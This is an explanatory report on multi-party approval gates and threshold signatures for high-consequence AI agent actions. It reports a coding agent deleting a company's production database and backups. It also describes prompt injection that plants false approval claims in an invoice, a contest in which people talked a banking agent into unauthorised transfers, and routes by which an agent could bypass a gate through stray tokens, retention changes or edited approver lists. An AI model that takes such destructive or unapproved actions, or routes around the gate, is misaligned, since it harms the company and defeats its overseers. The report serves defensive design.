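# Threshold Cryptography and Multi-Party Approval for High-Consequence AI Agent Actions

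## What multi-party approval is and how it works

Multi-party approval is a security control that blocks a sensitive action until several authorised parties have agreed to it. Banks use it for large payments, and software companies use it for changes to their live systems. It is meant to stop any one person, program or stolen password from triggering the action alone. The rule usually requires a set number of approvals from a named group, such as any three of five managers. In some systems, ordinary software counts the approvals. Others use threshold cryptography, which divides the power to sign among several holders so that no valid signature can be produced until enough of them cooperate.

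The best-known form of multi-party approval, dual control, protects nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, as the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes it, at least two cleared people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act. American missile silos build the rule into the hardware by requiring two keys for a launch, placed too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Use control adds a lock to the weapon itself, such as a permissive action link, which blocks arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered such devices for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands. In the memorandum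 behind the order, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes, from stopping "an individual psychotic" to making a seized weapon useless, and warned that the last was not yet fully achievable. The two-person rule relies on people watching each other, while the link allows a higher headquarters to withhold the code from the crew. Neither is perfect, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance.

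### Agents and tool calls

Companies now let AI agents operate systems in which a single command can do lasting damage. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on other systems through tool calls. To make a tool call, the model writes a structured request with a function's name and the values to use, and ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the function. The software's credentials determine what the call can do. The natural place for a check is after the model writes the request and before the software runs the function.

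In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with one call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. The account comes from the founder, Jeremy Crane, who blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he objected that Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent cross from one environment into another. Multi-party approval would have supplied the missing confirmation, but it would not have moved the backups or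 narrowed the tokens, either of which might have limited the damage without an approver.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

When approvers work through software, the gate needs a way to tell their approvals from forgeries. A private key is a very large number that its owner's device generates at random and keeps secret. Each private key has a matching public key, which the owner can share with anyone. The two are mathematically related, but nobody knows how to compute the private key from the public one in any useful time on today's computers.

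A digital signature is a value that the device computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the signature was made with a different key or if even one character of the message has changed. Because each signature is valid for only one message, a forger can't copy it onto another, as they could with an ink signature.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so signing software usually hashes the message and signs the hash. For approvals, approvers can sign an action hash, a fingerprint of the exact action with all its parameters. If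 they sign the hash of a $2,000,000 payment and someone then raises the amount by a dollar, the signatures no longer match. People cannot read a hash, so approvers depend on a screen to show them the action it represents.

In m-of-n approval, an action needs approval from any m of n named parties. The number m is the threshold, and a set of approvers large enough to meet it is a quorum. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker has to deceive or take over three people, while the company can still act with two people unavailable. In general, n − m + 1 absences or refusals block an action, which is three under this rule. A system can check the threshold by counting separate signatures from separate keys. This method is called a multisig, and it often runs inside a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). A system can also use a threshold signature, a single ordinary-looking signature that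 the approvers make jointly from their shares of one key, without ever assembling the key.

### One agent, three requests

Suppose a company lets one agent run its cloud systems, treasury and software releases. Most of what the agent does needs nobody's permission. Then it asks to delete a production backup vault, which holds copies of the live customer database, because the storage bill is high and the vault looks redundant. It also asks to pay $2 million to a new supplier whose invoice has arrived, and to deploy a new release of the company's product.

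For the agent, each of these actions is a single tool call with a few parameters: the name of a vault, an amount and a bank account, or a release identifier and the place to install it. The effects are harder to undo than the calls are to make. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at acceptable cost in the time available, and all three come close to being irreversible. Once the vault is gone, there may be no other copy to restore from. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but the chance shrinks as the recipient moves the money on. Engineers can usually restore the old release within minutes, but they cannot recall data that the new one leaked or repair every record it overwrote.

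All three requests may be sensible, since vaults do become redundant and new suppliers need paying. A flat ban would make the agent much less useful, so the company puts the three functions behind an approval gate, which holds an action until the required approvals exist. At first, the company requires any three of five named employees to agree.

### From request to execution

In the payment example, the agent first proposes the payment by issuing a tool call that names the payment function and gives the amount, currency, supplier's account and invoice reference. The agent has no bank credentials. This restriction matters more than any later step, because an agent with credentials could bypass the gate and pay the supplier directly.

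The gate then holds the request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this step for some of its own operations. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the service first checks that the requester has ordinary permission to perform the operation, and only then places the operation in a pending state, opens an approval session and emails the approvers. Approval therefore adds a condition to a permission the requester already has and never grants a new one. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* defines a requester as "the individual or entity" that makes the request, which could include an agent.

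The approvers then see who made the request, which operation it is for, when it was made, which account and region it came from, and any comment the requester added. They can approve or reject it. AWS counts silence as rejection, and a session expires after 24 hours, so a request that nobody reads lapses. If unanswered requests were approved after a day instead, harmful ones could go through whenever the approvers were away, such as on a public holiday.

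Gates differ in how they record approvers' decisions. AWS has approvers log in to a web portal, and the service keeps the record of their responses. Anyone who later verifies the approvals has to trust that record. In a gate that uses signatures, each approver's device signs the action hash together with an expiry time, and anyone who holds the approvers' public keys can check the signatures without trusting the gate's operator. For the $2 million payment, the company chooses signatures.

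The request now reaches the enforcement point, the component that refuses to run the action when approvals are missing. For the payment, this is the software that does hold the bank credentials. Before it sends anything, it should:

1. compute the hash of the payment it is about to make and compare it with the hash that the approvers signed;
2. check each signature against the public keys of the five named approvers, and count how many different people signed;
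3. confirm that the approvals have not expired and that nobody has used them before, since otherwise one set of approvals could pay the supplier twice;
4. confirm that the agent still has permission to request the payment.

The last check is for changes during the wait for approval. If an administrator has withdrawn the agent's access in the meantime, perhaps because it was behaving oddly, the payment should not go through even with three valid signatures. AWS likewise runs an approved operation only if the requester still has the necessary permissions, and it runs the operation with those permissions.

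The AWS service executes an operation as soon as it receives the required number of approvals. If three of five approvers must agree, the operation runs on the third approval, even if a fourth approver has just noticed a problem with the account number. Some approval gates require a pause before execution so that a late objection can still cancel the action.

Finally, the log records the approval session. The details AWS lists include the approval team, the operation, the requester's comments, the start and end times, each approver's response and when it was given, and the status of the request. A company that requires approval for an agent's actions also needs to keep this log where the agent cannot alter it.

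AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* says the service may be a poor choice for operations that must run immediately or whose risk does not justify the overhead of running approval teams. The service also works only on a predefined list of operations, and deleting a backup vault is not on it. The backup operations on the list cover access to a specially isolated kind of vault and the choice of the team that guards it. The company would therefore have to find or build another approval gate for the first of the agent's three requests.

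### What an approval establishes

After the payment has gone out, an auditor can use the record to establish who approved it, which exact request they approved, and when. The record identifies the approver only by key or login. A signature shows that a particular private key signed, and it looks the same if a thief used the approver's unlocked laptop. The hash identifies the request to the last character, but the approver agreed to whatever the screen displayed, and a faulty or compromised screen can display something else. The time matters because an approval can become outdated. The backup vault may have been redundant on Monday but the only good copy by Thursday, after a failure somewhere else.

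Signatures on a request don't establish what it will do once it runs, however many people sign. Three people can approve deleting the correct vault when no one has tried restoring the database from the other copies. The account number on a payment can match an invoice that a fraudster has altered. A release identifier can specify every byte of new software that contains a flaw none of the approvers knows about. In all three cases, the approval gate has worked as designed and the company is still in trouble. More careful review helps, but only with problems a reviewer can discover from the request.

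The nuclear rule is much stricter than the software versions that followed it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires each member of a two-person team to have technical knowledge of the task and to be in a position to detect wrong acts and respond. For the most sensitive configurations, both people must stay close by and observe every operation, so they can stop it partway through. Someone must also read the procedure aloud before each step, and the team must document the step afterward. An approver in the company's gate signs beforehand, perhaps on a phone, and has usually gone back to other work when the action starts. AWS, for example, does not email its approvers to tell them whether the operation ran.

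## Deciding which agent actions need several approvers, and where to enforce it

An agent can make more requests in a day than any team could read, so a company has to decide which actions need approval before it builds an approval gate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists reviewing every action as an anti-pattern, because tired reviewers start approving requests without checking them. It also warns that reviewing no actions "produces unbounded autonomy".

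### Sorting actions into tiers

The sorting starts with an inventory of every function the agent can call and the widest range of values each function accepts. One function can cover both trivial and ruinous actions. The call that deletes an empty test vault will also delete the production vault if the name changes. The company should therefore assign tiers to combinations of function and parameters. Four questions settle most cases:

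1. Can someone undo the action, how soon and at what cost? The answer should come from a trial, since a backup that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be useless.
2. How much damage could the worst single call do? An agent may normally pay invoices of $500, but if the function accepts any amount, one call can empty the account.
3. Would anyone notice in time to stop the harm? If the harm builds up over days, an alert and a way to cancel may do the job of an approval.
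4. What do many such calls add up to? If only payments of $10,000 or more need approval, the agent can send $2 million in 201 smaller ones.

Several people should approve an action if nobody can undo it and the total damage, including from repeated calls, would be large. One reviewer is enough if the damage is moderate, or if a repair is possible but expensive. Actions that do little damage and are easy to undo can run without approval. The company should remove the agent's access to any function it never needs, and require several approvers for any request that matches no rule.

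Applied to the agent's three requests, the questions give these answers:

| Request | Can someone undo it? | Worst single call | Time to notice | Repeated calls | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the production backup vault | Only if another copy restores properly | Permanent loss of customer data | Perhaps months, when someone needs the backup | Each copy looks redundant until one is left | Three of five |
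| Pay $2 million to a new supplier | Perhaps, if the bank acts before the money moves on | The whole sum | Days, if the real supplier complains | Small payments can reach the same total | Three of five; small payments to known suppliers run under a daily total |
| Deploy a new release | The old version returns in minutes, but leaked data does not | Depends on what the release touches | Minutes for a crash, far longer for a leak | Partial installations can add up to all customers | One reviewer; three of five if it alters stored data or handles secrets |

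Waiting does little harm for the vault, which runs up another day of storage charges, and usually little for the payment. But if a release closes a security hole that attackers are already using, every hour of waiting does harm, so the company will need a faster path for such releases.

AWS suggests a simpler baseline in which read-only operations need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval. AWS doesn't specify whether "stricter" means one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel, so a company still needs something like the four questions for its most dangerous actions. Letting agents read data without approval can also be risky, because a leaked customer list can't be recalled. The baseline catches such a leak only when the agent tries to send the data out, and only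 if the company has put every outgoing channel in the stricter tier.

The method for sorting requests into tiers must be hard to manipulate. AWS advises against leaving it to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could word that content so that the model rates the request as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules, applied by a policy engine for example, that combine what the action is with signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. A model can also rate the risk, and the rules then check its rating. A cautious company might let that rating raise a request's tier but never lower it.

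### The reviewing workload

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the rules send 1% of them to two approvers, and each approver needs five minutes per action. Approvals would take 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 minutes a day, or about 17 person-hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. Sending all 10,000 actions to two approvers would take about 1,667 person-hours a day, or more than 200 full-time jobs.

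The company's 3-of-5 rule would raise the load for the same 100 actions to 25 hours a day, or five hours for each of the five approvers, who presumably have other work. If 90 of the actions need only one reviewer and the other ten need three, the total falls to ten hours. Shorter reviews would also reduce the load, but one minute is hardly enough to compare a supplier's bank details with anything except the invoice.

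AWS's baseline can also take a lot of reviewer time. If a fifth of the agent's actions were low-risk changes and each needed one five-minute review, those changes alone would take 167 hours a day. To reduce this load, AWS offers persistent trust grants, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later requests that match it run without review. For example, the company could grant a monthly payment of a fixed amount to one landlord. AWS says each grant should cover a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and must be auditable and revocable. It says high-risk actions should not qualify, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS also advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future action of a type whatever its parameters, because they remove human oversight of that type.

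### Approving a system or approving each use

With a persistent grant, people exercise judgement when they make the grant, not before each action. American policy on autonomous weapons works similarly. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* governs weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must review it before formal development and again before fielding. These officials are "ultimately making the call on these systems", as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023), but they approve a type of weapon, not each use of it. The directive also requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the weapon's use, a standard that has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's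 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Even the review of systems has gaps. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises a provision that lets specified high-level officials waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

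The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September 2026. No reissued text appears to have been published since, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

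No published American defence document appears to require several approvers for an AI agent's individual actions. The closest is a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* mentions no minimum number of reviewers. Military targeting doctrine may be moving towards fewer approvals. A revision approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

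### Why the check must sit outside the model

The enforcement point should check that an action has the approvals its tier requires, because it can verify the signatures and block the action by refusing to use the credential it holds. Writing the rule into the model's instructions, such as "make no payment above $10,000 without three approvals", would be easier but less reliable. The model composes each tool call from all the text it has received, including the supplier's invoice, so an attacker can use prompt injection, planting a sentence in the invoice that claims the approvals have already arrived. The model also reads approvals only as text, so it cannot tell whether the signatures described are valid.

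Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured the gap between what models request and what the software executes. In their synthetic tasks, such as a $100 expense reimbursement, a message claimed an approval that might not match the official record. The model could not read the record, but it could request the reimbursement, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The tool that carried out reimbursements checked each proof of approval much like the company's payment software.

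In one experiment, the researchers supplied invalid proofs for false claims, with 240 cases for each of four models. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in none, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool executed none of these requests. After the refusals, the researchers gave the models an up-to-date copy of the record, and the models chose a safe step in all 257 responses. A gate that returns the current facts with its refusal may therefore prevent some pointless repeat requests, though the test covered only one further turn.

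The zero for executed actions is guaranteed by the design, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because the tool rejects every invalid proof. It therefore doesn't measure how often attackers would beat a real gate. Claude's zero for requests is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because in a separate experiment on unverified claims, Claude never requested the action even when the claim was true. A model that never acts would avoid requesting forbidden payments, but it would also fail to pay suppliers.

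The researchers also defined an "authority cut", the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It is κ = min |Q|, where Q is any set of signers that satisfies the rule. The cut is one under a single-signer rule and two under a 2-of-3 rule. The formula holds only if each signer controls a separate credential and honest signers refuse false claims. If two approvers share a password, the real cut is lower than calculated.

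Zhu and colleagues tested the cut by running 80 tasks with Llama. No false claim led to an executed action until the number of compromised signers reached the cut. Once it did, every false claim led to one. Llama was the only model to pass the study's screening for this experiment, and the screening partly selected for the expected behaviour. The result therefore confirms that the mechanism works but is weak evidence about models in general. It also shows a limit of the check, since the tool could not determine whether a properly signed claim was true.

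### Rules that run before each tool call

Fixed rules can decide most of an agent's requests without an approver. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport. The "passport" is a signed list of the functions an agent may use, with limits such as a maximum payment or a set of permitted recipients. Before each tool call, the framework that runs the agent pauses and sends the call to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is active, that it covers the function, that a policy exists for the function, and that the parameters stay within the limits. If any check fails, the engine denies the call. The engine doesn't use a model to decide, so the same input always gives the same answer. In a test of 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds.

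Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model itself stopped about a quarter of the attacks, never issuing a transfer request in 202 attempts. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

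The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Uchibeke describes the hardest level's policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would block every payment, fraudulent or not. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within limits. Either way, the contest did not measure how many legitimate payments the rules would have blocked. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. The useful finding is that people could often persuade the model to request a transfer, but persuasion had no effect on the policy engine.

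The reference software also did not yet let the engine send a request to a human, the feature that matters most for multi-party approval, although the specification allows it. The engine judges each call separately, so it would pass all 201 payments in the earlier example if each stayed within the limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals. Finally, the check runs inside the agent's framework, so an attacker who takes over that framework can skip it. A related problem arises when agents can run their own scripts, because rules might approve a harmless-looking script that contains a payment command. Uchibeke cites guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA that controls within an application are insufficient, because the application cannot track what happens once a separate program starts. The payment command will still fail if the bank credential is somewhere the script cannot reach.

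### Closing every other route

A gate controls an action only if every route to that action passes through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation. Zhu and colleagues make it a condition of their result and call a route without a check an unguarded edge.

Suppose the company requires three approvers for its payment function. Two years ago, an engineer wrote a refund script and left its bank access token in a configuration file the agent can read. That token gives the agent a route to the bank that needs no approvals. The agent could use it without intending harm, because if the payment function keeps returning an error, trying the token may look like an ordinary way to finish the task. The broad tokens in the PocketOS deletion opened a similar route.

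Even without a stray token, an agent may be able to bypass the approval requirement by calling a different API function (one that a service offers to other programs). For example, a company may require approval to delete backup vaults but not to change how long backups are kept. If the agent shortens the retention period to one day, the backups expire without any delete request. An agent that can edit the list of approvers, or the rules that sort actions into tiers, can also remove the approval requirement and then act. Some digital wallets have a similar weakness, because add-on modules can move funds without approval from the required number of signers.

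It is easier to find these routes by starting from the thing the company wants to protect. For each vault, bank account and live system, the company should:

1. list every credential and function that can change it, including those that people and old scripts use;
2. revoke the credentials nobody needs, and move the others out of the agent's reach;
3. put each remaining function that can cause the same harm behind the same gate;
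4. try to perform the action with the agent's own access while skipping the gate, and confirm that the attempt fails.

The company should repeat the last test whenever it adds a tool or a supplier changes its API. It can also check that every large payment on the bank statement matches a record in the approval log. A payment without a matching record points to a route that the inventory missed.

A credential taken away from the agent must still be stored somewhere. If the payment software holds the whole bank key, an attacker who takes over that machine can pay anyone without approval.

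## Splitting a signing key so that no single party can sign

If the bank accepts digitally signed instructions, the company can divide the signing key among its five approvers so that any three of them can sign a payment and no machine ever holds the whole key. This works only for credentials used for signing. The access token in the PocketOS deletion was closer to a password, which has to be presented whole, so a token like that still needs ordinary software to guard it.

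The company needs to split the key into shares so that any three can reconstruct it but any two reveal nothing about it. Simply cutting the key into five pieces would not work, because losing one piece would destroy the key, and a thief with four pieces would only have to guess the last fifth.

### Shamir secret sharing

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret among several holders so that none of them can recover it alone. Its simplest version uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. A dealer chooses a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can then work out the line and read off the secret.

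The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, which means that results wrap round at 17 as hours wrap round at 12. Take 7 as the secret and 5 as a randomly chosen slope, so that f(x) = 7 + 5x. The three holders receive these shares:

- holder 1: f(1) = 12
- holder 2: f(2) = 17, which wraps to 0
- holder 3: f(3) = 22, which wraps to 5

To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares, 12 and 5, by coefficients that depend only on who takes part, then add the results. Holder 1's coefficient is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and holder 3's is 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which wraps to 1. The coefficients are therefore 3 × 9 = 27, which wraps to 10, and −1 × 9 = −9, which wraps to 8. The sum is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which wraps to 7, the secret.

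Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share 12 alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 12; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 11; and each of the other 15 candidates also has exactly one matching slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 candidates remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer adds a term in x², so that it takes three points to determine the curve. In general, an m-of-n rule needs a polynomial of degree m − 1. Real systems use a prime of about 256 bits instead of 17.

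With Shamir's method alone, the dealer has the whole key when splitting it, and the machine that combines the shares has it when signing. An attacker on the combining machine could wait for the first approved payment, copy the key and sign every later payment without anyone's approval.

### Signing without recovering the key

The holders can avoid combining their shares if the signature scheme uses simple enough arithmetic. A Schnorr signature does. The signer picks a fresh random number r, known as a nonce, and computes R = gʳ, where g is a fixed public value. The public key is Y = gˢ, where s is the private key. Nobody can practically work backwards from R to r, any more than from the public key to the private one. The signer hashes R, Y and the message to get a number c, the challenge, and computes

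z = r + c·s.

The signature consists of R and z, and anyone can check it by testing whether gᶻ = R·Yᶜ.

The private key appears in this formula only once, multiplied by a public number. Each holder can therefore do part of the sum. Suppose holders 1 and 3 pick the nonces 4 and 6, and the challenge is 3. Using the coefficients and shares from before, they compute:

- holder 1: 4 + 3 × 10 × 12 = 364, which wraps to 7
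- holder 3: 6 + 3 × 8 × 5 = 126, which also wraps to 7

These partial signatures add up to 14. A signer with the whole key and the combined nonce of 10 would have computed 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which also wraps to 14. Both partial signatures equal the secret only by coincidence, because the numbers are so small. The bank would see an ordinary signature, and neither holder has learned the other's share.

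A holder must never use a nonce twice. If holder 1 reused the nonce 4 for a second message with a challenge of 5, the partial signature would be 9. An observer who saw both partial signatures could subtract them, 9 − 7 = 2, and divide by the difference between the challenges, also 2. The result, 1, is holder 1's share times the coefficient 10, so the share must be 12.

### Making a key that nobody has seen

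Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every holder act as a dealer. Each holder picks a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. In the example, holder 1 could pick 3 + 4x, holder 2 9 + 6x, and holder 3 12 + 12x. Holder 1 then has the values 7, 15 and 24 from the three lines. They add up to 46, which wraps to 12, the same share as before. The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, so the key is still 7, but nobody knows it because each holder knows only one of the three numbers that make it up.

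A dishonest holder could send points that don't lie on any one line. To prevent this, each holder also publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient. Holder 1 publishes g³ and g⁴. Holder 3, who received the value 15, checks that g¹⁵ = g³·(g⁴)³, which is true because 3 + 4 × 3 = 15. The check reveals neither coefficient.

Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* describes a way around this check. Each holder is supposed to use a polynomial of the agreed degree, but the check also accepts one of higher degree. If holder 3 secretly adds an x² term, the combined line becomes the curve 7 + 5x + x², and any two holders who try to sign will fail. Holders 1 and 3, for example, would have shares 13 and 14, and their usual coefficients would give 4 instead of the key, 7. With an x³ term, signing would need four holders, and there are only three, so nobody could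 ever use the key again.

The security firm Trail of Bits found ten vulnerable implementations, including the reference code for FROST, the most prominent scheme for splitting Schnorr keys, and began telling their maintainers in January 2024. An attacker can use the flaw to destroy a key but not to steal anything, though any money already held under the key is lost. The fix is to count the published values and stop if any holder has sent too many. A company can also catch the fault by having each of the ten possible groups of three sign a test message before the bank registers the key. Trail of Bits found the problem while reviewing code for a client, the cryptocurrency exchange Chainflip, when a different, unusual check led reviewers to wonder what a longer polynomial would do. Chainflip's code already counted the published values.

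### The two rounds of FROST

The signing example used one nonce per holder, which is safe only if signing sessions never overlap. Suppose an attacker controls holder 3 and opens many sessions with holder 1 at once. Holder 1 publishes a value for its nonce in each session. The attacker then chooses its own values so that the challenges in all those sessions add up to the challenge for a message holder 1 has never seen. Adding up holder 1's replies gives holder 1's half of a signature on that message. An agent that sends many payments for approval in parallel would give an attacker the overlapping sessions this attack needs.

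FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in 2024, prevents the attack by giving each signer two nonces. In the first round, each signer picks two random numbers, d and e, and publishes gᵈ and gᵉ. Signers can do this before they know the message. In the second round, a coordinator sends each signer the message and the full list of published values. Each signer hashes these with its own identifying number to get a binding factor b. It then computes its partial signature as before, using d + b·e as the nonce. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures.

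In the earlier example, holder 1 might have d = 1, e = 5 and a binding factor of 4, which gives a nonce of 1 + 4 × 5 = 21, or 4 after wrapping. Changing the message or any published value changes the binding factor, and so the nonce. The attacker can no longer make replies from different sessions add up, because each adjustment to its own values also changes the honest signer's contribution. Multiplying a single nonce by the binding factor would not be enough, because the factor is public and the attacker could divide it out.

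The signers have to settle who is taking part before the second round because the coefficients depend on the group. If one of three approvers drops out halfway through, the others have to find a replacement and start again. The coordinator can check each partial signature against that holder's public data and identify anyone who sends a bad one, but it cannot finish without a valid one from every participant. It never needs the key, so an attacker who takes over the coordinator can delay signatures but not forge them.

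### Why ECDSA is harder to split

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, and many systems accept only ECDSA, an older scheme. ECDSA is the one that Bitcoin, Ethereum and most major blockchains use, as Blockworks notes, although Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures since 2021. An ECDSA signer computes

w = k⁻¹ · (h + u·s),

where k is the secret nonce, h is the hash of the message, u is a public number derived from the nonce, and s is the private key. The formula multiplies two secrets, k⁻¹ and s. If two holders have the pieces a₁ and a₂ of one secret and b₁ and b₂ of the other, the product is a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂. Holder 1 can compute the first term alone and holder 2 the last, but the middle two each mix secrets from both.

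Many threshold ECDSA systems use a protocol by Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder, in its 2018 or 2020 version (GG18 or GG20). When the protocol needs the product of two signers' secrets, the pair turns it into a sum and each signer keeps one part. The operators of THORChain, a network that swaps cryptocurrency between blockchains, give an example in their third report on a theft from the network. Alice holds 4 and Bob holds 23. Alice encrypts her number with the Paillier scheme, which lets others do some arithmetic on an encrypted number without reading it. Bob multiplies the encrypted 4 by 23, adds a random mask of 11 and sends the result back. Alice decrypts 103 and Bob keeps −11. Their numbers add up to 92, the product of 4 and 23, and neither has seen the other's secret.

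This step makes threshold ECDSA slower and much more complicated. In a THORChain group of 18 validators (the computers that run the network), 12 must sign, and each repeats the exchange with the other 11. Every exchange also needs proofs that both sides used valid numbers, and a mistake in a proof can expose a key share.

### How one THORChain validator obtained the whole key

In 2023, researchers published BitForge and TSSHOCK, two groups of attacks on GG18 and GG20 software. Both exploit a Paillier public key that a dishonest participant has deliberately made flawed. In 2026, an attacker combined that weakness with two others and took about $10.7 million from THORChain.

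Anyone can run a THORChain validator after posting a bond. According to THORChain's timeline, the attacker's validator joined on 13 May 2026 with a bond of about 635,000 RUNE, the network's own currency. The network assigned it at random to one of five vaults, each with a signing key shared among its validators. During key generation, each validator publishes a Paillier public key, a number that should be the product of exactly two primes of about 1,024 bits each. The attacker's key was instead the product of 17 primes of 17 bits each and one very large prime. The other validators' software checked that the number had the right length, no prime factor below 1,000 and no repeated factors, and the bad key passed all three tests.

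THORChain's third report uses small numbers to show how small prime factors in a Paillier public key let an attacker recover a validator's secret. Suppose the attacker's public key is 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7, and an honest validator's secret is 23. Instead of a genuine secret, the attacker sends 105/3 = 35. The honest validator multiplies it by 23 and adds a mask of 11, which gives 816. Paillier arithmetic wraps around at the public key, so 816 becomes 81. The attacker decrypts 81 and divides it by 35, which gives 2 with 11 left over. The 11 is the mask, and the 2 is the remainder when 23 is divided by 3. Sending 105/5 and then 105/7 reveals that the remainders for 5 and 7 are 3 and 2. The only number below 105 with all three remainders is 23.

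Two safeguards should have stopped this with real numbers. The first is a proof that the number sent is no larger than a genuine secret, which has about 256 bits. The attacker's numbers had about 2,031 bits. The proof includes a commitment that ties it to the number sent, but THORChain's software accepted a commitment of 1. This breaks the tie, because multiplying by any power of 1 changes nothing.

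The second safeguard is the mask, which is normally far too large to separate from the answer as was done in the example. The honest validator proves that the mask is valid by sending the challenge times the mask, plus a random blinding number. In THORChain's illustration, the challenge is 100 and the mask is 46. A blinding number of 35,000 gives a sum of 39,600, which reveals little about the mask. A blinding number of 350 gives 4,950, which reveals that the mask is just under 50. The software chose blinding numbers about 256 bits too short.

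Each exchange gave the attacker one remainder, and about 16 of them were enough to work out another validator's share. To collect remainders faster, the attacker deliberately failed the next step of the signing protocol, so the vault's validators kept retrying the same transaction. According to THORChain's second report, this happened 864 times in two and a half days. The attacker received a small penalty for each failure, which looked like a routine validator fault. On 15 May, the attacker had enough shares to rebuild the key and signed transfers alone.

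THORChain's validators also check balances before they sign, and they refuse any transfer that would leave a vault short. That check could not stop an attacker who no longer needed the other validators. Likewise, spending limits in the approvers' signing software would protect the company's bank account only while nobody had the whole key. Another THORChain check, which compares expected and actual balances, detected the loss within minutes and stopped activity on several blockchains, but the money was already gone.

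THORChain calls the theft a zero-day attack because nobody had published the combination of flaws, but each flaw already had a fix. THORChain was running an old copy of software written by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had fixed two of the flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024. Any one of those fixes would have stopped the attack. THORChain's engineers had looked at the known attacks in late 2025, concluded that they didn't work against their version, and concentrated on replacing GG20. Their judgement was reasonable for each flaw alone, and changing cryptographic code carries risks. But a company that depends on such a library probably can't tell which minor flaws an attacker could combine, so it is safer to install the fixes.

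The pattern would also have been easy to see in the totals, because one validator accounted for far more than its share of the failures, but nobody was counting them. THORChain now plans to monitor failures by validator, and its patched software requires a proof that each Paillier key has exactly two prime factors.

### How Chainflip lost a key shared by 150 validators

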